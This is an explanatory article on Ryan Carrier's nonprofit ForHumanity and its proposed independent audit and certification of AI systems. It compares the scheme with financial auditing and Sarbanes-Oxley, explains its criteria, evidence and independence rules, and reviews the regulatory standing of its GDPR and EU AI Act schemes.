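# Ryan Carrier and ForHumanity's independent audit of AI systems

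## Ryan Carrier's case for auditing AI like company accounts

Ryan Carrier is an American former fund manager who runs ForHumanity, a nonprofit he founded in 2016 to study and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Its volunteers write pass-or-fail rules for organisations that build or use AI. Trained outside auditors would check AI systems against those rules, much as accounting firms check the books of public companies, and would certify the ones that pass. ForHumanity calls this arrangement Independent Audit of AI Systems.

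An "audit" here is a check by an outside party against fixed rules, ending in a finding of compliant or not compliant. In an assessment, the reviewer advises an organisation on how to improve or comply, but certifies nothing. Certification is the issuing of a certificate after a successful audit, and accreditation is official confirmation that the firm issuing it is competent and impartial. Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) told the US standards agency NIST, in *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, that certified practitioners carry out audits on the public's behalf, using rules that a third party wrote. An auditor bears the risk of wrongly vouching for a system.

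Two European laws shape much of ForHumanity's work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations collect and use personal data. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to the high-risk ones.

### From a hedge fund to a volunteer network

Carrier spent 25 years in finance. According to ForHumanity, he worked on an emerging-markets database at the International Finance Corporation, in Standard & Poor's index business, and then at Macquarie, where he ran Investor Products. In his last job before ForHumanity, he spent eight years running his own hedge fund, Nautical Capital, which used AI algorithms to manage money. He said in *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, a Pondering AI podcast interview with Kimberly Nevala, that he had survived running the fund but had not thrived.

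Carrier was winding up the fund in 2016, when his sons were four and six. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release that year, which Carrier also remembers for Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. He told Nevala that people in finance "live and breathe risk management", while technology companies were moving fast and breaking things, and the contrast frightened him. He started ForHumanity as "a nonprofit public charity with no money and no plan". ForHumanity first wrote about independent audit in 2017.

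Carrier ran ForHumanity on his own for some years, and was still doing so in March 2020, when he says it began to grow, in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*. In a September 2021 letter to NIST, he put the membership at more than 500, though other pages of the same submission give 400 and 450. On Nevala's podcast, recorded after the US election of November 2024, he claimed 2,500 people from 98 countries. According to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, anyone who wants to help draft the rules needs only to supply a contact address and sign a code of conduct. The totals therefore don't show how many members do the drafting.

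### Why an outside check

Carrier told Nevala that most people want to do good work, and they do it until they get distracted or busy, or the boss wants the job finished by next week. Then they leave risk controls and compliance work unfinished. He argues that this changes when people know someone from outside will check their work, whether a teacher in a classroom or an auditor in a company.

He cites no research for this step. He overstates it when he calls third-party review the only thing that works, because later in the same conversation he credits lawsuits and customers with changing how companies behave.

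Carrier also argues that regulators usually act after someone has been hurt, and that a fine does not undo the injury. His example is the $1.4 billion that Meta had to pay Texas over its handling of biometric data. He is certain that obeying the law would have cost less, and guesses that it might have cost a hundredth as much. He admits he does not know what Meta earned from the data. If it earned more than it paid, the penalty was a cost of doing business, which is how Carrier says he has often heard people describe such fines.

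Regulators also miss a great deal. In 2024 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that organisations would be ready for the EU AI Act as it phased in over the following year. Carrier strongly disagreed. He wrote in the review's *Responsible AI / Panelist* that many organisations still fell short of the GDPR nearly six years on. He expected the same under the new law, with companies carrying on in the gap between enforcement and "undiscovered noncompliance".

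Carrier therefore concludes that AI systems should be audited before they harm many people. If the rules are public, a company can follow them from the earliest design stage, and an auditor can find failings when the system goes into use. He calls this "proactive enforcement", with the auditor acting on society's behalf. He told AI Data & Analytics Network that it should be mandatory for every high-risk AI system.

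The conclusion holds only if the rules cover what causes harm and auditors are willing to fail their clients' systems. ForHumanity tries to ensure that willingness by barring a firm from auditing any client it has advised, but the client still pays the auditor, as in financial auditing.

### Companies, customers and warnings

Carrier has little faith in companies' checks on themselves. He and his colleagues wrote in 2021 that corporate self-regulation had a poor track record, and by 2024 his tone was harsher. He told the MIT panel that organisations were not doing enough to manage AI risks, and accused large technology companies of firing whole teams that worked on responsible AI and of quietly undermining policy and standards. On the podcast, he said that OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had written in favour of independent audits, had come nowhere near having one and had "no chance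 in hell" of passing. He did not describe examining OpenAI's systems, so this is his opinion rather than a finding.

Carrier rejects the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, saying there is no evidence for it. He argues that cars in the 1920s and airlines in the 1940s were dangerous, and that the safety culture that followed produced some of the best inventions in both industries. He concedes that a product that could have come out in February might have to wait until May. For a company racing its competitors, that three-month delay may be its only objection. Carrier answers that the extra work later brings steadier profits and more trust from customers.

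He would also make companies tell users about residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has taken its precautions. His model is American drug advertising, where, as he describes it, a minute-long commercial spends thirty seconds on a happy family in the woods and thirty on side effects, including death. He thinks some lawyers and doctors would have avoided embarrassing themselves if OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with a similar warning that it invents sources and that nobody should use it for legal briefs or medical diagnosis. In the 2024 panel he strongly agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI to customers, and also asked for user guides and descriptions of the data, with an exception for trade secrets.

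Nevala pointed out that people do not read terms and conditions, and that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its maker to list everything that might go wrong. Carrier proposed plain language and a short notice that pops up just before use, which deals with the first problem but does less for the second. A drug company can list side effects because it has run trials of one drug for a stated condition, but a chatbot has no such defined use.

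Carrier names three forces that change companies, which are laws, lawsuits and market demand, and he considers demand the most robust. "You're voting for it", he says of anything people buy. His emphasis on demand fits awkwardly with his wish for compulsory audits, since buyers who could reliably tell a safe AI product from a dangerous one would have less need of an auditor. He seems to connect the two ideas through certification, which might let buyers tell the difference.

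ForHumanity also wants organisations to keep control of the systems they run. Its 2021 submission lists "controllability of autonomous systems" among the things to manage, under resilience, robustness and "model obedience". The framework covers a system from design to decommissioning. In the same document, Carrier and colleagues favour testing the outputs of finished systems, in the manner of US transport-safety investigators, but place most of that testing outside the audit criteria. An auditor would check that the organisation had shown its system to be valid and reliable and was monitoring it for change. Someone else would search the finished system for dangerous behaviour that the organisation had missed.

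### Enron and the record of financial audit

The collapse of Enron in 2001 is a problem for anyone who holds up financial audit as a model. The American energy company had kept false accounts for years, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved them. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Carrier says Andersen's consultants advised Enron on moving risk and cost off the balance sheet, then told their audit colleagues how to treat the result.

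ForHumanity answers that Enron was an outlier "of the most extreme kind", in contrast to "the 99.99% of regular audits". It blames Andersen's double role, which Congress addressed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by restricting the other work that auditors may do for the companies they audit. ForHumanity concedes that determined fraudsters will always beat a transparent system. It also credits the discovery of the fraud to investors and analysts who studied what Enron had to disclose. That is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for audit, because Andersen had signed off on Enron's accounts.

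The 99.99% figure is unsourced. Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect the auditors of public companies, are a better guide to ordinary audits. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the share was 23% in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, based on inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms. The earlier figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), which first put the 2024 rate for all firms at 39%.

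| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four US firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts are correct. The auditor may have skipped a test that the company would have passed, and inspectors often cannot find out because they see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but not its books. The deficiency rates also don't represent all audits, because inspectors mostly choose ones they consider risky. According to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025 for risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four. They found three deficient, all from the group chosen for risk, and the inspection did not show that Deloitte's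 opinion was wrong in any of them.

The inspections measure whether the auditor did the work before signing, which matters more for a certificate than how often disasters like Enron happen. The figures don't contradict ForHumanity's claim that such disasters are rare. But in the riskier part of the market auditors have often not done the work, and results vary widely by type of firm. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY but 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Jha puts the rate at 58% for non-US firms outside the global networks. If a new trade in AI audits starts with small firms and untried methods, its results may be closer to those of the worst firms than the best.

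Some observers also doubt the latest improvement. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a commentator put the odds of the Big Four's overall improvement in 2025 being chance at 1 in 14,000. The commentator suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Worldwide, by contrast, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose again in 2025, according to a survey of audit regulators covered in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

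In finance, a public inspector has to check the auditors, and people argue about whether that inspector is independent enough. In ForHumanity's design, accreditation bodies would have to do much of the same job for AI.

### What accounting has that AI lacks

Accountants have a common unit, money, and long-established definitions of revenue, debt and profit. AI auditors have far fewer agreed measures and definitions. Carrier gives the example of drift, in which a model's behaviour moves away from what the buyer agreed to. No law fixes how much drift is too much, and he treats the limit as an ethical choice for the organisation. Two companies could therefore choose different limits and both comply, and a buyer comparing their certificates would not see the difference.

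Rumman Chowdhury, who has organised public tests of AI systems, has complained that methods for evaluating AI lack rigour and validation and so offer a "false hope of remedy". When Nevala raised this complaint, Carrier agreed and said that most organisations fall short on data quality, bias and the validity of measurements. Pass-or-fail rules let an auditor be certain whether a company has done what the rule demands, but they cannot fix a weak measurement.

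AI standards are also still developing. In 2021 Carrier and his colleagues considered none of the published international or European AI standards relevant to ForHumanity's schemes. In 2024 Carrier did not expect the European standards for the AI Act before 2025. He also told the MIT Sloan Management Review panel that international codes were not yet aligned enough for global companies, although he thought a careful reader could infer a common core of duties from them.

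Carrier says that companies adopted financial rules voluntarily between 1973 and 1975, before the SEC made them file annual and quarterly reports, and he hopes AI audits will spread in the same way. His dates are wrong. Compulsory audits for American companies that sell shares to the public date from the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, about forty years before the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, began work in 1973. Many large companies did pay for audits before the law required them, which gives Carrier a partial precedent, but the system he wants to copy grew mostly after audits became compulsory.

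ForHumanity told NIST in 2021 that American rules on AI would probably arrive piecemeal unless a body such as the SEC issued a sweeping order. Carrier now sees some demand for audits without such an order, because corporate buyers have begun asking suppliers about bias, personal data and explainability. But he himself points out a weakness of voluntary adoption when he discusses disclosure. Companies that treat their users fairly will want to show it, while those that don't will stay away.

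## How a ForHumanity audit is meant to work

To get a ForHumanity certificate for an AI system, a company would first have to hire a firm licensed to award one. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) describes the rest of the procedure. The August 2023 edition appears to be the latest. It explains how audits should be done but does not report on any actual audits.

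### Who does what

ForHumanity writes pass-or-fail rules, which it calls criteria, and groups them into certification schemes, each for one law or purpose. It also trains and tests auditors, and licenses the firms that use its schemes commercially.

The certification body carries out the audit and issues or refuses the certificate. It contracts with the auditee, the organisation whose system it audits, and is liable if it certifies a system wrongly. A pre-audit service provider is a consultant who works for the auditee alone. The consultant can help the auditee prepare, but guarantees nothing and is not liable if the auditee fails.

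ForHumanity leaves the accreditation of certification bodies to a national accreditation service, such as UKAS in Britain. It leaves governments and regulators to make the law, approve or reject criteria written for it, and punish violations.

To become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor, a person takes an online foundations course and at least one course on a particular scheme, scores 70% on the quizzes and passes supervised closed-book exams. ForHumanity does not yet require a degree or an apprenticeship, though it might in the future. In *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, Carrier (2021) thought few people would master all the law, ethics and cybersecurity involved, so he expected teams of specialists to do the audits. He also warned that an AI auditor's knowledge would go out of date much faster than an accountant's.

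### Drawing the boundary

A hypothetical supermarket chain has built software to rank the résumés of applicants for store manager jobs. The chain and its certification body begin by writing the target of evaluation into their contract. This is the system or data process that the audit covers, and its boundaries. The chain supplies a diagram of where personal data enters, moves and leaves. The chain also identifies the AI component, gives its legal basis for using the data, and flags anything that might stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

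In this example the process begins when an applicant uploads a résumé and ends when a recruiter sees a ranked list. A second program, which scores video interviews, falls outside the boundary, and the chain has to justify leaving it out. The certificate would cover neither the interviews nor the recruiter's final choice. An applicant who saw the certification mark on the careers page could easily think it covered both. ForHumanity forbids boundaries that are likely to mislead the public, but the auditee proposes the boundary.

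One tool may need several certificates. ForHumanity often requires an auditee to comply with more than one scheme at once, such as those for the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Under its UK GDPR scheme, an AI component from an outside supplier needs its own certificate.

The certification body then draws up a certification plan that lists the evidence the auditors expect to see, the dates of any physical tests, and the access they need to buildings or networks. The auditors confirm the scope at an opening meeting and deliver the result at a closing meeting.

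### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

Every criterion contains one of three verbs, which ForHumanity explains in the manual and on its web page *Independent Audit of AI Systems*. The examples here are invented and do not come from its catalogues.

The word SHALL marks a requirement, as in "The company shall tell applicants that software will rank their résumés." A company that fails even this one criterion gets no certificate, because ForHumanity does not allow partial certification.

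SHOULD marks a recommendation, as in "A recruiter should read every résumé that the software places in the bottom tenth." The chain can pass either by following the recommendation or by recording that it has accepted the risk of not following it and why it finds that risk tolerable.

MAY marks a free choice, as in "The company may let applicants see their ranking." The chain passes either way if it documents its decision with the pros and cons, but the choice can make further criteria apply.

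Two chains with identical software could therefore earn the same certificate even if one has recruiters read the lowest-ranked résumés and the other files a memo explaining why it doesn't. A good candidate whom the software misjudges has a better chance at the first chain. The memo has some value as a record that managers knew of the risk and accepted it, but the applicants bear that risk and have no say in whether it is tolerable. The auditor's report can distinguish "sufficient" from "mature" compliance only if the auditor's contract provides for it, and that distinction might separate the two chains.

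ForHumanity wants yes-or-no rules because it expects auditors who face vague ones to be cautious and fail the client. An auditor who hopes to keep the client might pass it instead. The verbs don't remove judgement either, since even a SHALL criterion requires "sufficient" satisfaction and the certification body decides what is sufficient. *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021) gives the example of a rule that all employees must complete a training course. Whether they all did so is a matter of fact, but the company can choose to hold the course in a classroom or on a website. An auditor could confirm that everyone had finished the course without knowing whether anyone had learned from it.

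### Six kinds of evidence

ForHumanity specifies a kind of evidence for each criterion. The certification body may substitute a kind that gives more assurance, but not one that gives less. The examples again come from the invented supermarket chain.

| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract | The agreement with the firm that stores applicants' data |
| Correspondence | Emails in which managers approved a new version of the software |
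| Internal log, register or database | A record of every change to the ranking model |
| Internal procedure manual | Instructions for recruiters who want to override a ranking |
| Public disclosure document | The notice on the careers page that software ranks résumés |
| Physical testing | A session in which the auditor watches the software rank test résumés |

The first five are all records, and the sixth, physical testing, can be too. ForHumanity lets the auditor choose whether to do this testing by examining records of past events, such as the company's replies to people who asked for their data, by watching staff perform a task, or by testing the technology directly.

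ForHumanity tries to stop companies from passing an audit with paperwork that nobody follows. A high-level policy is not enough to show that a procedure is in use. If the chain has identified a risk and a remedy, it must show that it applied the remedy. For a disputed decision, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, the trade-offs considered and the residual risk accepted.

A company could follow a careful process and still end up with software that ranks women too low. The auditor would probably catch this only if a criterion required testing the rankings and the test was good.

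### The certificate and how to lose it

The certification body writes a report with a private version for the auditee and a public version, whose contents depend on the law. The report records which software versions the auditors inspected, when, and what evidence they kept. If the auditee fails, it gets a list of deficiencies, but the auditor may not coach it on fixing them. If it passes, it may display ForHumanity's mark. According to ForHumanity's *Authored work acceptable use standards*, the mark shows that a product or company has passed an audit and is not an endorsement.

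A certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. When the criteria change, the auditee has until its next annual audit to meet the new ones. A significant change to the system requires an updated certificate sooner. For example, the chain would need one if it began using its résumé software to decide which managers to lay off.

If the rankings have drifted beyond the chain's own limit seven months after the audit, the certification body can send a written warning with a deadline and the remedy it expects. A data breach or a lapse in monitoring can also lead to a warning. If the chain does not fix the problem, the certification body can withdraw the certificate. It can also withdraw the certificate after action by a regulator, a successful lawsuit over the system, or fraud in the evidence.

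All this depends on the certification body finding out. ForHumanity sets no inspections between annual audits, so the body would have to learn of it from the chain's own monitoring, a complaint or the press. The certification body then sends its letter of withdrawal to the chain, and the manual does not require it to tell applicants.

### Committees and the Axon resignations

ForHumanity requires auditees to have an Algorithmic Risk Committee, which deals with issues such as bias, privacy, security and drift, and a separate Ethics Committee. It also requires specialist committees for some systems, such as those that affect children. Committee members, senior managers and developers take at least two or three hours of training a year, on subjects such as people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

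Small firms may not have enough people for this, so an officer who reports directly to top management can take over a committee's duties. ForHumanity does not restrict this option to small firms, so the supermarket chain could use it too. When a firm uses it, the audit report must note that the arrangement is riskier and less mature. The certification body prepares the letter that transfers the duties, although it is supposed to stay out of its client's compliance work.

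In *The Rise of the Ethics Committee*, Carrier (2021) argued that developers lack the training to make ethical choices about their own systems and have a conflict of interest when they try. He called most existing ethics committees "window dressing" and blamed the companies rather than the members. At the time, he wanted trained ethics officers to make these ethical choices. In his later interview on Pondering AI, he described a more modest role, in which a committee member advises the company in confidence, like a therapist, on how a decision fits its declared values. The company then decides, and a member who cannot accept the result should leave quietly and campaign only from outside.

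Carrier cites the ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, as an example of how not to behave. He told Nevala that the "entire" board became activists and walked out when Axon, which he called a surveillance drone company, considered arming its drones after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned. The board had 12 members, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) and Barrett's *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022). Input's *Axon's ethics board resigns over CEO's dystopic Taser drone plan* gives the number as 13, in a correction to its earlier claim that every member had left. Axon was not new to weapons, since it used to be called Taser.

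The board had also given Axon the advice that Carrier says it owed the company. The Record, a news site, reported that the board spent more than a year studying a narrower plan, in which police would use Taser drones in place of guns. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who resigned say that the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot, and worked out what controls the pilot would need if Axon went ahead anyway. On 2 June 2022 Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and public places under constant AI surveillance, although the members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Their main reasons for leaving were that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, that the surveillance would harm people who were already overpoliced, and that the drones had no realistic chance of stopping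 mass shootings.

Axon halted the project on 6 June, the date of the resignation statement (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The resignations may not have been the only cause, but private appeals had failed a few days earlier. Axon remained interested in the field, and by September 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup.

Carrier is right that people who leave can no longer advise, but his rule assumes that the company asks for advice before it acts, and Axon had stopped asking. If all nine had left quietly, the public would have lost a warning from the people who knew the plans best. Quiet departures also fit poorly with a system that relies so heavily on disclosure.

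### Independence and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

ForHumanity's ban on advising and auditing the same client lasts only 12 months. A consultant who finished preparing the supermarket chain in March 2027 could audit it in April 2028, when the chain might still be using procedures the consultant wrote. NCQA, an American organisation that certifies auditors of health-care data, makes them wait two years, though its rule covers the members of the audit team rather than the whole firm.

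Under a second rule, consultants and certification bodies may not regularly and "excessively" refer clients to each other, because they could become too comfortable with each other's work. ForHumanity gives no figure for what is excessive, and a criterion that vague would be hard to fit into one of its own schemes.

ForHumanity says its approach to independence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron scandal. The Act bans auditors from selling certain services to audit clients, including bookkeeping, valuation, the design of financial computer systems and outsourced internal audit. Auditors may sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. Carrier and Brown overstate the Act's restrictions when they write that an auditor may receive nothing from a client except the audit fee. ForHumanity's own rule is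 stricter than the Act, because it bars certification bodies from selling any other service to an audit client.

The Act is stricter in other respects. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over after five years, and a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited. ForHumanity's manual has no rotation rule and does not say who inside the auditee should choose the certification body, so the supermarket's head of recruitment could pick the firm that audits the recruitment software.

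### Who pays, and who oversees ForHumanity

The most obvious threat to an honest result is that the auditee pays for the audit. Bucheli acknowledges in *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* that a certificate is worth a lot of money to an auditee, who may therefore press the auditor for a false pass. Auditors must report such pressure to their employer's compliance team and to ForHumanity's Ethics Committee. This rule helps when a client makes threats, but less when an auditor knows without being told that a strict firm may not get next year's contract.

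Carrier relies more on liability. He and Brown say that liability effectively bankrupted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. But a criminal case over shredded documents did much of the damage by driving away Andersen's clients. An AI auditor's risk of liability would depend on whether courts let people such as rejected job applicants sue, which will differ between countries.

The accreditation service provides an outside check on certification bodies, which must also let ForHumanity inspect any reports and working papers it chooses. The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors in the United States, does similar work but gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers. ForHumanity collects licence fees from the firms it inspects, due when those firms are paid, so it would lose income if it expelled a careless licensee with a lot of business.

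Licence fees are not unusual in certification. The food-safety organisation FSSC also charges certification bodies and forbids them to sell its audits without a licence, according to its *Requirements for licensed CBs*. ForHumanity offers every licensee of the same kind identical, non-negotiable terms, which should prevent favouritism. The greater difficulty is that ForHumanity holds so many roles at once, whereas in American finance one body writes the accounting rules, state boards license the accountants, and the PCAOB carries out inspections.

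An auditee or certification body that thinks a criterion needs changing or suspending can appeal to ForHumanity's executives, and Carrier, the executive director, responds. He may convene a panel of ForHumanity's senior volunteers, excluding anyone with a conflict of interest. Those deciding the appeal must consider, among other things, how to minimise the certification body's own risk. A successful appeal holds for a year. An applicant who thinks a criterion is too weak cannot appeal under this procedure.

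Carrier responds to worries about concentrated power by pointing to ForHumanity's openness. He contrasts it with the seven-man committee behind America's accounting standards board. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) lists the number of contributors as more than 3,200. Members can comment on a draft word by word. But ForHumanity decides which comments to accept, its board votes on the standards, and Carrier can exclude a participant, who can appeal to him or the board.

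The stronger safeguard is a regulator with the power to reject the criteria. Once a regulator has approved a scheme, ForHumanity cannot change it without permission. If no regulator has approved it, ForHumanity sets the rules and decides when changes take effect.

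## The GDPR and EU AI Act schemes and their legal standing

ForHumanity has asked British and European regulators to approve its data protection schemes, but there is no sign that any regulator has done so. The EU AI Act has no procedure for approving a private scheme. A company can still pay for a ForHumanity audit and advertise the result, but the certificate would have no special standing under either law.

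### What the schemes contain

ForHumanity began drafting its data protection schemes in August 2020. The schemes now cover the EU, the UK, California, Brazil, India, Bermuda and the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws. The EU and UK schemes have separate versions for controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf.

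ForHumanity began working on the AI Act on 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission proposed the law, and followed it through each draft. ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* lists one scheme for providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and one for deployers, who use them. A supermarket chain that built its own résumé software would be both, while one that bought the software would usually be only a deployer.

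Some criteria go well beyond the law. According to ForHumanity's *UK GDPR*, a web page on version 2.6 of the British scheme, the auditee's committees for ethics, algorithmic risk and children's data all report to the chief executive. The UK GDPR itself requires none of these committees, so a company could obey the law and still fail the audit. ForHumanity also refuses to certify a system unless its operators can stop it from processing personal data and can make it delete that data. This requirement is closer to the law, which often gives people a right to have their data erased.

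The scheme may conflict with the GDPR on one point. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, and ForHumanity says the chief data officer may fill this role. Article 38 of the GDPR forbids giving the data protection officer other duties that create a conflict of interest. A chief data officer usually decides how the company uses data, so a person holding both roles would be checking their own decisions.

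ForHumanity's criteria often refer to "Relevant Legal Frameworks" instead of naming particular laws, so that they can be used in many countries and don't have to be rewritten whenever a law changes. The auditee's managers have to work out which laws apply. But whether a company follows the relevant laws has a yes-or-no answer only after someone has interpreted them, and lawyers often disagree about the interpretation.

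### Several certificates at once

ForHumanity wants AI Act and GDPR certificates together. Its 2023 manual calls it "nonsensical" to check an AI system that uses personal data against one law and ignore the other. Checking both is sensible for the people affected, because an applicant rejected by the résumé software has little reason to care which law was broken.

Under the British scheme, the certificate a supplier needs depends on how it built its AI component. A supplier that used British people's personal data as a controller to develop the component needs a controller certificate. One that used no such data needs a "standalone" processor certificate, and one that built the component with or for its customer needs an "integrated" one. A company could therefore fail certification because its supplier refused to be audited, and a small employer has little power to make a large software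 company accept an audit.

ForHumanity has since loosened its position, at least for hiring software. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions*, a draft released on 20 January 2026, suggests combining the hiring scheme with five others: CORE, which sets basic governance rules, and schemes for the AI Act, the GDPR, disability access and cybersecurity. Only CORE or the AI Act scheme is compulsory. Unless the compulsory scheme itself requires a GDPR certificate, an employer could certify its hiring software without one, a combination ForHumanity had called nonsensical.

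### Local law and gender equality

ForHumanity puts each country's laws and "shared moral framework" above its own values. According to its manual, for example, ForHumanity supports gender equality but will write criteria without it for a country that does not accept the principle. It wants to leave such questions to elected officials and avoid "legislating" through an audit.

This argument has some merit, because a private American charity has no mandate to set another country's social policy, and a regulator would be unlikely to approve criteria that contradicted local law. But many governments are not elected. The ruler of Dubai, for example, enacts the laws of its financial centre, although those laws ban sex discrimination at work.

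ForHumanity could also ask for more than the law does, as it already does with committees. Countries that do not require employers to treat women equally seldom forbid it, so ForHumanity could usually require equal treatment there without asking anyone to break the law. Under its present policy, a company in such a country could display ForHumanity's mark on software that ranks women lower because they are women. The company would still need an ethics committee, because ForHumanity treats some principles as non-negotiable everywhere, including transparency, independence and ethical oversight.

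The policy makes no difference in the EU or the UK, which both ban sex discrimination in employment. But it depends on ForHumanity knowing local law, and in one of its examples the manual wrongly describes socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic in Scotland. The Equality Act does not list it as one, although Scottish public bodies must consider socioeconomic inequality when they make strategic decisions.

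### How GDPR certification works

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR set up an official certification system, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. The British text, *Article 42 Certification*, makes certification voluntary and limits each certificate to three years, while ForHumanity sets a limit of 12 months.

Anyone may write criteria, but a data protection authority must approve them. In Britain this is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the EU, a national authority can approve criteria for its own country after consulting the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. Criteria for the whole EU need the EDPB's approval, and certificates based on them are called European Data Protection Seals. *How to get a certification mechanism approved?*, a guide from the French authority, CNIL, warns that the exchange with other countries adds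 several months. For a European seal, the EDPB looks closely at how the criteria adapt to national laws.

Under Article 43, the data protection authority, the national accreditation service, or both accredit the firms that issue certificates. CNIL's *Accreditation Requirements* (2025) are for firms that want to certify against criteria already approved under Article 42. A ForHumanity licence does not replace this accreditation, and no licensee can issue an official GDPR certificate based on ForHumanity's criteria until a regulator approves them.

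An official certificate is only evidence that particular uses of data met the approved criteria when someone checked. Under Article 42, it does not reduce the company's responsibility to obey the law. The regulator can still investigate and fine the company, but under Article 83 it must take an approved certification into account when it decides on a fine. The EU's text also lets regulators fine certification bodies that neglect their duties. This supports Carrier's hope that auditors will fear the consequences of passing a company carelessly, but only for audits within the official system.

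### Where ForHumanity's applications stand

ForHumanity submitted its British scheme to the ICO and lists its status as "in progress". In July 2026 the scheme was not on the ICO's register of approved schemes, which included schemes for disposing of old computer equipment, for age checks and for services that children use. The ICO is reviewing all its approvals because Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025, and any scheme still awaiting approval will also have to fit the new law.

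In Europe, ForHumanity has submitted only its scheme for controllers, and describes what auditors could do with the scheme "if approved". The EU's register, EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in August 2026. None of the first ten belongs to ForHumanity. The older entries include earlier versions of two well-known schemes and Greek and German rules for accrediting certification bodies. ForHumanity is unlikely to be among the few others, since it would have good reason to announce an approval. ForHumanity's European branch is a French association, but CNIL's *List of approved certification mechanisms* (2026), dated 14 January, does not include a ForHumanity scheme either.

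Approval of the controller scheme might not be enough for many companies. If the European version has the same rule on suppliers as the British one, some suppliers would need certificates under processor schemes that ForHumanity has not submitted.

Europrivacy, a scheme owned by the European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg, has got much further. In October 2022 the EDPB made it the first European Data Protection Seal. It covered almost any use of personal data by organisations in the European Economic Area, but not the use of genetic data. According to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*, the EDPB also accepted it on 15 April 2026 as a safeguard for sending personal data outside Europe. French companies can already apply to accredited certification bodies for a Europrivacy certificate.

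Europrivacy's success shows that an independent group can get a broad scheme approved. ForHumanity has the harder task of persuading regulators to accept detailed rules on AI, including some that the GDPR does not contain. It also separates roles more strictly than the GDPR requires, since the law allows a firm to certify against criteria it wrote. Some schemes in the EU's register belong to certification or consulting firms, such as TÜV NORD CERT and BDO Austria.

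A GDPR certification scheme needs both approval and an accredited certification body before anyone can use it. CNIL has approved a scheme from the French law firm Lexing, but in January 2026 nobody could apply for it because no certification body had accreditation. ForHumanity would face the same problem if its own scheme were approved.

### The age-check certificates

ForHumanity has argued that official approval does not guarantee rigour. Its *Appendix G* (2022) reviewed seven certificates for companies that check or estimate people's ages online. The certificates were on the website of the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body whose criteria the ICO had approved. ForHumanity concluded that none of them contained enough evidence that the product worked reliably for people under 18. In its view, they might be good enough for keeping children off adult sites, but not for meeting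 the Children's Code, the ICO's rules for online services that children are likely to use.

ForHumanity noted that testing had left out people aged 17 and under. The certificate for one company, Privately, gave a reliability of 95.69% but excluded bias, data protection, security protocols and age-appropriate design. A parent who saw only the percentage could easily think the product was safe for a 12-year-old.

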